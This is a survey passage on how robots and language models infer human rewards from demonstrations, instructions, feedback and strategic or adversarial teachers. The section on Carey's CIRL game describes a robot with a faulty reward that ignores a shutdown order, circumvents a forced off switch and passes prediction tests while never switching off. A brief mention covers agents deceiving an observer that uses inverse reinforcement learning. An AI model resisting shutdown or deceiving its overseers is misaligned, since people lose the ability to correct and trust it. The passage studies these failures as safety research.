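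However, a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

### Predicting people and understanding them

Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of the teachers did not make it better at inferring the reward. Milli and Dragan used a mixture of the literal and teaching models, which predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model did alone.

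They proved that a better predictor can even make inference worse. In their example, a person has one of two reward functions, which the robot considers equally likely, and takes one of three actions. The data are nine choices by people whose reward is known, and two models try to account for them:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1: choices in the data | 2 | 1 | 0 |
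| Reward 2: choices in the data | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Reward 1: probabilities in both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Reward 2: probabilities in model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Reward 2: probabilities in model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 gives the nine choices a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033. Model 2 gives them (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, so the choices are four times as likely under model 1.

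The inferences can be compared by multiplying the probabilities that the robot gives to the correct reward after each choice. Under both models, only people with reward 1 choose action A and only people with reward 2 choose action C, so only the three choices of B affect the comparison. Under model 1, the robot gives each reward a probability of 1/2 after B, and the product is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under model 2, it gives reward 1 a probability of 1/3 and reward 2 a probability of 2/3. Of the three people who chose B, one had reward 1 and two had reward 2, so the product is 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. Model 2 is therefore better for inference, even though it is the worse predictor.

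The published proof has an exponent of 3 in place of the last 2. That would give 8/81, or about 0.099, and reverse the conclusion. The 3 appears to be a slip, because only two people with reward 2 chose B.

The example works because two errors cancel out. The robot considers the rewards equally likely, but six of the nine choices come from people with reward 2. If its prior matched the data, model 1, the better predictor, would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 only 16/125 (0.128). The general claim still holds. A model that overestimated how often people choose B by the same factor for both rewards would predict choices badly but infer the reward as well as a correct model, because Bayes' rule uses only the ratio between the two probabilities.

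Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to help people become good teachers, and that simple robots may be easier to teach.

### A robot that no action can correct

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac replied in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that literal robots can leave a person with no way to get what they want. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks and have already stacked one block on another. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

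Suppose the person wants the wide shape, to which the robot gives a prior probability of b. A literal human who wants the wide shape always places the third block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start with either position and chooses the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the literal robot's belief is

P(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

This is an upper limit because it assumes the person never makes a mistake. The robot will finish the wide shape only if its belief is above 1/2, which requires 4b > 1 + b, or b > 1/3.

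If b is 0.1, the block at the side raises the robot's belief to only 0.18, and it puts the last block on top. If the person puts the third block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the person wants the tall shape and adds a block at the side. Either way, the two of them build the tall shape. If the same person wanted the wide shape every time, the literal robot would first get it right on the fourth attempt.

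A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants the tall shape to put their block on top. The two positions are equally useful to that person, but a block on top makes their goal obvious, while a block at the side carries some risk that the robot will add another one there. The robot therefore takes a block at the side as evidence that the person wants the wide shape. As the assumed reliability of the human grows without limit, the robot's belief in the wide shape approaches 1 for any b above zero.

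Lazarski and Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning finds the best pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty for the person. The calculation takes about as long as it would if the robot knew the goal. They leave open how to handle signals that only narrow down the possible goals.

The robot has to assume that people respond to quite small differences in average reward. Suppose each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1, and the imagined literal robot is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. When b is 0.1, a person who wants the tall shape gains only 0.2 on average by choosing the top. The pragmatic robot will finish the wide shape only if it assumes that the human's β is above about 10.

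Milli and Dragan's ranking still holds in this example. If b = 0.1 is right, so that one person in ten wants the wide shape, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 90% | 100% |
| Literal human | 90% | 55% |

The literal robot builds the tall shape every time. The pragmatic robot misreads half of the literal humans who want the tall shape, and it does better than the literal robot on average only if more than 78% of people teach. In Milli and Dragan's data, which came from a different task, 70% of people trying to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal model.

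The reply is strongest when the robot's prior is wrong. Milli and Dragan's proof requires the literal robot to be the best response to a literal human, and a literal robot with a bad prior is not the best response. Suppose half of all people want the wide shape and the robot still starts with b = 0.1. The literal robot succeeds 50% of the time with either kind of human, while the pragmatic robot succeeds 75% of the time with literal humans and every time with pedagogic ones. With literal humans, the pragmatic robot does better than the literal robot whenever more than a third of people want the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac did not test the method on people, so nobody knows how many would put their block on top to make themselves clear.

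### Errors in the reward formula

The pragmatic robot can revise its guess because its list includes both shapes and the value of each. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examined a robot with a mistake in its reward formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had argued that a robot unsure of the reward has a reason to obey an order to switch off, since the order is evidence about the reward. Carey objected that this works only if the robot's model lets it draw the right conclusion from the order.

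In Carey's game, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. A risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the robot thinks the risky plan is worth 2 + 52θ. To this robot, the risky plan looks better than the safe one for either value of θ, so nothing it learns about θ will change its mind. When θ is 1, the human loses 50. On average, the best the human can achieve is

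0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

so they would be better off without the robot.

Adding an order to switch off, worth 0, does not help if the robot can decide whether to obey, because the faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from carrying on. If the programmer forces the robot to obey, the human can ask for the safe plan and switch the robot off if it starts on the risky one. This strategy earns 0.9 on average, but a faulty robot that can find a way around the switch will use it. Offering the robot a large reward for switching off makes a sound robot switch itself off too. Offering exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the switch carries some penalty for the robot, and fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

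Carey chose numbers that make the danger clear. If the probability of the sign error were below about 6%, the human would benefit on average even without a switch. The game proves that the earlier theorems do not apply when the reward formula is faulty, but it does not show how common such faults are.

Checking how well the robot predicts people would catch some faults. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed that a robot should follow orders for a while, test its model against them, and keep obeying if the model predicts badly. Carey describes a robot that passes this test and still fails because its software treats a better action and a worse one as the same. The human always chooses the better one, so the robot's predictions are perfect, but when it starts acting for itself it always does the worse one. If the better action is switching off, the robot never switches off. Carey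 would therefore have a small, separately verified program control the switch, so that it works even if the robot's reward, prior or list of actions is wrong, and give the robot no reason to disable it.

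## Learning a reward from instruction in words, from 2020

A robot can learn from an order to switch off, or from any other instruction, only if it can work out what the instruction implies about the reward. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues proposed one method for learning from orders, demonstrations, answers to comparison questions, pushes on a robot's arm and spoken instructions. It treats each as a choice from a set of options and interprets that choice with the Boltzmann rule.

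### One formula for every signal

A reward function scores what the robot does, so a sentence has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues therefore use a grounding function, which links each option c to the trajectories that the option stands for. If r̄(c) is the average reward of those trajectories, then

P(c | r) = exp(β r̄(c)) / Σ exp(β r̄(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options. For each kind of signal, the designer has to supply a set of options and a grounding:

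| Signal | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Push on the arm | Every possible push | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every sentence the person might have used | All trajectories that fit the sentence, equally likely |

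Suppose a person tells a robot to avoid the rug. The robot can stay where it is, cross the rug to the door or go round the rug to the door. Staying and going round both fit the instruction. The robot considers two rewards equally likely. Either the person wants it at the door without crossing the rug, so that going round is worth 4 and the rest 0, or they want it to stay, so that staying is worth 4 and the rest 0. If the person could have used three sentences, their average rewards are:

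| | "Stay there" | "Avoid the rug" | "Go to the door" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it at the door, off the rug | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wants it to stay | 4 | 2 | 0 |

At β = 1, the first person says "avoid the rug" 47% of the time and the second says it 12% of the time, so this instruction raises the robot's belief that it should go to the door from 0.5 to 0.80.

The sentence has the same average reward in both rows, so the robot learns only from what the person did not say. If the designer leaves "stay there" off the list, the two probabilities become 50% and 88%, the robot's belief falls to 0.36, and it stays put. Such omissions are hard to avoid with language, because nobody can list every sentence a person might have considered.

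For language, the formula is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, which psychologists use to explain how people understand each other. In that model, a literal listener takes words at their dictionary meaning, a speaker chooses words for their effect on the literal listener, and a pragmatic listener works out what the speaker meant. A literal human, who ignores what the robot will infer, would have little reason to give an instruction, because it achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. A demonstration, by contrast, can get a job done even if no robot is learning from it.

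### What people say when they can say anything

An instruction such as "take the left one" specifies an action, while a description such as "red ones are bad" gives part of the reward and leaves the robot to work out the action. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied which kinds of feedback people use when nothing restricts them.

In the experiment, 208 people played a ten-round game in pairs. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, whose values only the teacher could see. The teacher could then type any message. Teachers evaluated what the learner had done ("good job") in 63% of rounds, described which shapes were valuable in 34%, and named a better action ("top left would have been better") in only 6%. They tended to describe the shapes early on and to praise the learner as the learner improved.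 Teachers probably named actions so rarely because a route is hard to put into words in this game, so the percentages would differ for a task such as cooking, where actions are easier to name.

The researchers then built learners that turn each message into two things, a score ζ for how positive it is and a list f of the features it concerns. Praise concerns the shapes just collected, "top left" concerns the shapes in that corner, and a description concerns the features it names. The learner assumes that

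ζ = w·f + noise

and updates its belief about the weights w by Bayes' rule. One version went only by the explicit sentiment. A "pragmatic" version added two rules: a feature mentioned without comment is good, and features that the teacher leaves out are probably less valuable.

With 148 new human teachers, the first version earned 34.7% of the maximum score, averaged over ten rounds. The pragmatic version earned 42.8%, and a small neural network trained on the earlier games earned 35.0%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they could see their score. The pragmatic rules are crude, since after "yellow is bad" the robot also lowers its estimate of pink's value. They still helped with real teachers, who often typed just "pink circles" and expected the learner to understand.

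The pragmatic learner did best, scoring 58% on new levels, when the researchers gave it only descriptions from the recorded games. It scored 50% with only praise and criticism, and 32% with only instructions. It treats "good job" as a measure of how much the behaviour was worth, which is doubtful. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. A teacher may praise a mediocre round because the one before was terrible, and the learner would then overrate the shapes it had collected.

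### When to instruct and when to describe

Two years later, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked which kind of sentence a helpful speaker should choose. In their task, a guide advises a tourist who will pick one mushroom from each of H patches. The guide sees only the first patch. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and its pattern (spotted 1, solid 0, striped −1). The guide wants to maximise

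(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a future patch

Suppose the first patch holds a spotted red mushroom, a solid red one and a spotted blue one, worth 1, 0 and −1. The tourist takes each sentence at its word and picks at random when it doesn't help. The average reward per patch is then:

| The guide says | This patch | A future patch | Average, H = 1 | Average, H = 2 | Average, H = 4 |
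|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| "Green is +2" | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The instruction is best if the tourist will visit only this patch. If the tourist will visit four patches, the guide should talk about green mushrooms, even though there are none in sight. Sumers and colleagues use the number of patches, H, as a measure of the robot's autonomy, so a closely supervised robot needs instructions, while one that will work alone needs descriptions.

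The robot can therefore also infer how far ahead the speaker was thinking from whether they chose an instruction or a description. Their best listener considers several values of H along with the possible rewards. It treats an instruction as mainly about the present patch and generalises more from a description.

In an online experiment, 99 people each advised 28 tourists by choosing sentences from menus. Each tourist had one, two or four patches to visit, and this number is H. All but three people used both instructions and descriptions. As predicted, they favoured instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. From these 2,772 sentences, a literal listener earned an average of 0.79 per future patch, and the listener that inferred H earned 0.94. Always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75. Listeners that assumed a fixed H earned 0.83 and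 0.91. A listener that was given the true H earned 0.93, slightly less than the one that inferred it, which suggests that people did not always plan for the number of patches they were told about.

Interpreting the speaker as a teacher helped here, although it had not helped with the real teachers in Milli and Dragan's data. One reason may be that a literal listener learns so little from an instruction that reading more into it risks little. An instruction about one mushroom is useless to a literal listener in a patch without that mushroom, and most of the improvement came from instructions. The researchers also chose the speaker's β to fit these same sentences.

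The model assumes that speakers care only about the listener's reward, which sometimes makes exaggeration worthwhile. The simulated literal listener picks a spotted mushroom over an unknown one with odds of about 20 to 1 if it hears that spots are worth 1, and about 400 to 1 if it hears 2, so the guide should sometimes say 2. Participants regularly told the truth instead, even though this somewhat reduced the tourist's reward. A robot could learn more from such people than this model allows, because it could treat their numbers as the true values.

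### Combining words with actions

People often speak while doing something, and expect their actions to make the words clear. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a robot that uses both. Their method, CLIPS, treats the human as someone who has planned for both players, carries out their own part and mentions some of the rest. It works as follows:

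1. For each possible goal, the robot computes a joint plan for the human and itself, with Boltzmann-rational choices.
2. It works out how likely the human's actions so far would be under each plan.
3. It lists short commands that would summarise the important steps of each plan, and a language model estimates how likely each command would be to produce the sentence the human used.
4. It multiplies these probabilities by its prior belief in each goal.
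5. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost, given its belief.

Suppose a person wants one of three gems. The left and right gems each need a different red key, and the far gem needs a blue one. The person walks left, which leads to both the left and far gems, and asks for "the red key".

| | Left gem | Right gem | Far gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of walking left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of asking for the red key | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
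| Belief from walking alone | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Belief from words alone | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Belief from both | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The robot has now identified which red key to fetch. But it must not count its own behaviour as evidence of the human's goal. If it has stood still so far and treats that as part of the human's plan, it will conclude that the goal requires no help.

On 30 puzzles with keys, doors and gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 from words alone and 0.31 from actions alone. Of the help it chose, 97% was optimal, compared with 65% for the better of two robots that interpreted instructions literally and 83% for 100 people who judged the same kind of puzzle. In a simulated household, CLIPS could also infer how many utensils to bring when someone set out three plates and asked for "the forks and knives".

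The researchers wrote the puzzles and instructions, drawing on how people had communicated in earlier trials, and simulated the human whom the robot helped. The 100 participants interpreted instructions but did not give any. In the model, the speaker mentions a random selection of important steps. A real speaker may leave out a step because it is obvious, because they mean to do it themselves or because they forgot. Each reason calls for different help, but CLIPS has no way to check with the speaker which one applies.

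### Language models as interpreters

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide what the demonstrator cares about, whereas in CLIPS the model only estimates how likely a sentence is. A robot arm learns how to carry a coffee mug from demonstrations with short instructions. A demonstrated path that curves past a laptop and a person may be meant to avoid either of them, or neither, and the instruction "stay away" leaves this unclear. The language model compares the path with the shortest one and infers what the demonstrator was probably avoiding. It then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene, which include the positions of the gripper and the laptop, are relevant.

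The robot learns its reward by maximum-entropy IRL, with a penalty whenever a change in an irrelevant number changes the reward:

total loss = IRL loss + λ × change in reward from irrelevant numbers

The simpler method of deleting the irrelevant numbers worked poorly because the language model sometimes marks a relevant number as irrelevant. A penalty lets the demonstrations override such a mistake. An earlier method that gave the instruction to the reward model as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

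Hwang and colleagues made vague instructions by removing words from clear ones, so that "stay away from the laptop" became "stay away" or "laptop". The language model's suggestions for these instructions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. The method assumes that the person's words explain why their path differs from the shortest one. This was a fair assumption on the real robot, where two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations. But a novice's path may also bend because the arm is awkward to move, and the language model would then be used to explain the bend by something in the scene.

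### Asking what the speaker meant

Both the demonstration and the instruction can be unclear, so many systems from 2026 ask the person to clarify. According to *CLARA* (2026), most methods that link instructions to images still assume that the first instruction fully expresses what the person wants, but an instruction like "clean this room" rarely does.

The systems differ in how they decide that an instruction is unclear. *CIRRA* (2026) uses a language model to check that each action in an instruction matches exactly one of the robot's skills and has a definite location. If not, the robot offers the person a list of possibilities. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a test in which a language model plans for the same request several times, with the objects listed in a different order each time. If the plans differ, the request is probably ambiguous. *MIGU* (2026) keeps probabilities for the objects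 and places a person might mean, based on their words and where they point. It weighs the benefit of asking a yes-or-no question against the bother of answering it.

In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out that questions chosen only for information gain can be too hard for people, whose wrong or hesitant answers then require more questions. Their robot also considers which attributes of an object people find easy to judge.

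Whether a model should ask for clarification also depends on the speaker. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this with a game in which language models build structures from coloured blocks. Two scripted speakers, Pia and Lisa, sometimes leave out a colour or a number. The missing detail always matches the previous structure when Pia is speaking, but in only 4 of 12 cases when Lisa is. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5.

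Asking and then building correctly earns 5 points. A guess that is right with probability p earns 20p − 10 points on average, so the builder should guess only if p is above 0.75. Over 12 unclear instructions, guessing earns 120 points with Pia and loses 40 with Lisa, while asking earns 60 with either. The builder should therefore learn to guess with Pia and ask Lisa.

GPT 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, rated their confidence lower for Lisa's unclear instructions, so they could detect the difference. But when they could ask questions, they either asked both speakers too often or guessed when they should have asked. Training may partly explain this, since *AssistanceZero* argues that training on people's ratings of single replies discourages clarifying questions. Newer models may do better.

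Lisa is a useful test case because most of the methods above assume a speaker like Pia, who omits only what the listener can work out. A robot that expects a speaker like Pia will confidently misread Lisa, much as a pragmatic robot misreads a literal human.

### Speakers who adjust to the machine

People change how they speak depending on who is listening. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found, across eight languages, that people pick up a conversation partner's wording about as much from language models as from other people. An earlier study had found a difference, but its chatbots often made little sense. The language models in the 2026 study copied their users' wording far more than people do.

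If a robot calls something "the clutter" and the person then asks it to clear away the clutter, the person may only be repeating the robot's word. Jeon and colleagues' formula would treat the request as a free choice from all the available sentences, and so as evidence of what the person thinks of the objects. People probably adopt a robot's wording unconsciously, and doing so does not mean that they know what the robot can understand. Participants in Hilpert and colleagues' study wanted to tell robots facts that the robots could not use. Sumers and colleagues' mushroom model, by contrast, assumes that speaker and listener agree on what every sentence means.

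A robot can influence what people attend to by telling them what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu took much the same approach as in their work on comparison questions, but had the robot request new demonstrations. To find neglected features, the robot compares how much each feature varies with the variation expected from someone attending to it and from someone who isn't. Wide variation may also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, so the robot says, for example, that it is unsure how to handle the distance to a laptop, and asks the person to demonstrate again.

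The robot also interprets the two sets of demonstrations differently, using a low β for the laptop feature in the first set and a high one in the second. In simulation, it recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than a robot that asked about features at random.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm in three ways. The robot asked for demonstrations without comment, showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers told everyone in advance what mattered, and the robot always named the right feature. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst path and the best.

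| Before the new demonstrations | Change in quality |
|---|---|
| No comment | −0.018 |
| The robot showed its path | −0.016 |
| The robot named the feature | +0.021 |

The improvement is small, and it came largely from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal weight, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017, no better than the other methods. When they applied the special weights in all three conditions, the remaining differences could have been due to chance. But those weights are justified only when the person's focus is known, and here it was known because the robot had named the feature. The explanation also changed the demonstrations, as people who heard it became less consistent about the other features.

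Naming the feature did not make teaching feel noticeably easier. Five people preferred it, and five preferred seeing the robot's path. After seeing the path, people often misjudged which feature the robot had neglected. One participant liked seeing the path because it let them make the smallest possible change to what the robot was already doing. Such a demonstration stays close to the robot's own path, so a robot that treats it as a free choice will overestimate how happy the person is with that path.

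## Teachers whose interests differ from the robot's task, from 2019

Almost everyone in the earlier sections wanted the robot to learn the truth, and those who taught badly gained nothing by it. In the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the rules ensure this by giving the human and the robot the same reward. The exception was the walker who stayed on the pavement to keep a robot off the grass. People have a similar reason to mislead a robot when they share it with others who want something different, or when the robot is working against them.

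### Two people and a thermostat

Suppose Ana and Ben share an office and a robot controls the heating. Ana likes 20 degrees and Ben likes 24. At temperature t, Ana's reward is −(t − 20)² and Ben's is −(t − 24)². The robot infers each person's reward from the temperature they choose in a demonstration. It then picks the temperature that maximizes the average of the two inferred rewards, which is halfway between their choices.

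| Ana shows | Ben shows | Robot sets | Ana loses | Ben loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 24 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| 16 | 28 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 16 |

By exaggerating, Ana gets her favourite temperature and doubles the combined loss. Ben can restore the compromise by showing 28, but Ana then does best by showing 12, and each keeps exaggerating further. If the dial runs from 10 to 30, Ana ends up showing 10 and Ben 30. The robot then sets 20 because that is the middle of the dial, and it would do the same for any pair in which one person prefers less than 20 and the other prefers more. Knowing that both people exaggerate therefore doesn't help it work out what they want.

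People can also invent a preference. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people care about different features. Suppose one wants a chatbot's answers to be detailed and the other wants them to be friendly. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, while answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on friendliness. If both people report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 3/4. If the first person pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, A's total drops to 1/2 and B wins with 3/4. The first person's reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second person's falls from 1/2 to 0.

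### Demonstrations as votes

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the cooperative game to a robot that serves several people, called its principals. Each person knows and tries to maximise their own reward, while the robot tries to maximise a combination of all the rewards, such as their sum.

The researchers tested the apprenticeship version of this game with a robot that pools everyone's demonstrations and applies maximum-entropy IRL, so that it matches the average feature totals in the pool. If there are N people and one of them wants the robot to produce the totals f*, that person should aim to demonstrate

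N f* − (the sum of everyone else's totals)

For Ana, this is 2 × 20 − 24 = 16. In a grid with three features, a simulated person did best by being honest when the other person had similar preferences, and by misleading the robot when their preferences were very different. A second paper under the same title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), showed that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent manipulation. The manipulator must still know or guess what the others will demonstrate.

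A better way of combining demonstrations can't solve the problem in general. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if a voting rule has at least three possible outcomes and isn't a dictatorship, some voter's best vote will sometimes depend on how the others vote. Fickinger and colleagues treat demonstrations as votes and the robot's behaviour as the outcome, so the theorem applies when people care little about the demonstration itself. Choosing the outcome at random doesn't avoid the difficulty. Gibbard later proved that a random rule under which no one's best vote ever depends on the other votes must be a lottery over rules that either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose from a menu.

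The same problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of their answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons approximates a Borda count, which scores each answer by how often people prefer it to the others. Suppose three people rank the answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. B wins eight comparisons, A wins seven and C wins none. If the two who rank A first falsely claim to prefer C to B, B drops to six wins and A comes first with seven. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore describes collecting feedback as a problem of designing incentives.

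### Making exaggeration expensive

Ana's exaggeration was free because she didn't have to sit in a cold office. Suppose instead that the robot learns from m days on which she sets the temperature and has to work in it, and then controls the heating for n days. If Ben is honest and Ana shows e degrees less than she likes, her total loss from the two periods is

m e² + n(2 − e/2)²

which is smallest at e = 4n/(4m + n). If the two periods are equally long, she exaggerates by 0.8 degrees instead of 4. If the robot's period is ten times as long, she exaggerates by 2.9 degrees. On a dial with only whole degrees, honesty is best for her once her own period is at least 1.75 times as long as the robot's.

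This is the idea behind what Fickinger and colleagues call a collegial mechanism, in which people get enough of their reward from their own actions that lying would leave them worse off. They proved that honesty is always best if the demonstration has enough weight that the smallest loss of reward in it exceeds anything the person could gain from the robot. No finite weight is enough on a smooth dial, because Ana can always exaggerate by a little less. In their grid experiment, the strategic person became honest only when the weight on the demonstration passed about 100, compared with a weight of 1 on steering the robot.

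Smaller stakes still reduce the incentive to lie. Suppose three voters choose among three options, each voter's values for the options add up to 1, and ties are broken at random. If the other two vote for a voter's second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to that voter on average. Voting for the second choice is better if that option is worth more than 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible preferences. If voters also receive one instance of the option they vote for, as they would in a demonstration, only a ninth of possible preferences give them a reason to lie.

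Even honest demonstrations can omit information the robot needs. Suppose one person values curry at 0.6, soup at 0.4 and fish at 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Soup has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate making it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that grants each person an option only the first time they choose it, so that people go on to choose their next favorites. With M options, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(M log M) times what the robot achieves on average, which is a weak guarantee when there are many options.

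### An opponent who hides the reward

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies people whose goals are the opposite of the robot's. Its main example is a computer network with an attacker and an automatic defender. As in the cooperative game, only one side knows θ, which here describes what the attacker wants, but the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

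Suppose the attacker wants either payment records or control software, with equal probability, and each is on its own server. The attacker first probes one server and earns 1 if it is the right one. The defender sees the probe and can block one server. The attacker then attacks the target server and earns 4 unless the defender has blocked it.

| What the attacker probes | Best defence | Attacker's average reward |
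|---|---|---|
| Always the target | Block the probed server | 1 |
| Always the other server | Block the server not probed | 0 |
| Either one, at random | Block the probed server 62.5% of the time | 2.5 |

The attacker does best by probing at random, which leaves the defender's belief at 1/2. A literal defender, who assumes that attackers probe the server they want, would always block the probed server and so lose 4 to any attacker who probes the server it isn't targeting. If the main attack were worth less than 1, the attacker would probe its target openly, because hiding it would lose more than it gained.

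The coordinator that solves the cooperative game doesn't work here, because an attacker has no reason to follow a shared plan. The defender can't apply Bayes' rule either, because it doesn't know the attacker's policy and so can't calculate how likely each action is under each goal. Zhang and colleagues' defender instead solves a related game, called the dual game. It keeps one number for each possible goal and updates these numbers from the attacker's actions and their results. These numbers, which are not probabilities, are enough to find the policy that does best against the most damaging attacker.

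In simulations on small random networks, attackers earned less against this defender than against one that had learned a reward from past attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can't hide a goal indefinitely because it must eventually pursue it. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how agents can act to make an observer using IRL infer any wrong reward, one particular wrong reward, or a reward that leaves two goals hard to tell apart. The walker who keeps a robot off the grass is trying to make it infer one particular wrong reward.

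### Rules that reward honesty

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. If Cleo, who likes 21 degrees, joins Ana and Ben, the robot can use the median of the three reports:

| Rule | Robot sets | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average, everyone honest | 21.7 | 8.7 |
| Average, Ana shows 15 | 20 | 17 |
| Median, Ana shows 20 or less | 21 | 10 |

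Under the median rule, Ana can change the temperature only by showing more than 21, which moves it further from what she likes. The loss from this protection is the difference between 10 and 8.7. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out such protection here, because it covers rules that must work for every possible set of preferences. In this example, each person has one favourite temperature and likes others less the further they are from it.

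Kleine Buening and colleagues applied the median to RLHF. They first proved that without restrictions on preferences, a strategyproof method with k people can achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case. Dictatorship, for example, is strategyproof, but if one option is worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to nine others, while another is worth 0.99 to all ten, the dictator's choice earns a total of 1 instead of 9.9. Methods that aren't strategyproof can do even worse. In one recent method, a single dishonest person can destroy almost all of the reward.

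Their own method estimates each person's weights, takes the median for each feature and allows for uncertainty by planning for the worst case. It assumes that the robot can adjust every feature independently. With d features and n comparisons per person, nobody can gain more from lying than an amount on the order of √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover the range of possible behaviour. The loss compared with the best policy is on the order of

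√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding people reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of people doubles, each person has to answer four times as many questions to keep the second term the same.

The first term also requires preferences to be spread evenly around their average, a condition missing from the published proof. Suppose 60 people slightly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 like them a lot, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the robot never jokes. Asking more people with the same mix of preferences would not change that.

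Votes have a similar drawback, because two people who gain 0.1 each can outvote a third who loses 1. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved that a majority vote on each decision the model will face is strategyproof if everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same features. People can't exaggerate how strongly they feel, since a vote records only which option they prefer. Following the preferences of a randomly chosen person is also strategyproof.

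Payments can preserve information about how strongly people feel. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) studies a grid operator that pays households to change when they use electricity and learns their discomfort from comparisons. The payments make each household's profit depend on the estimated total cost to everyone, so lying leads to a plan that is worse for the liar too. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, a household that overstated its costs gained up to 0.22 if the operator paid what it asked, but at most 0.03 under this scheme. However, the operator may have to spend more than it takes in, and many projects have no way to pay people.

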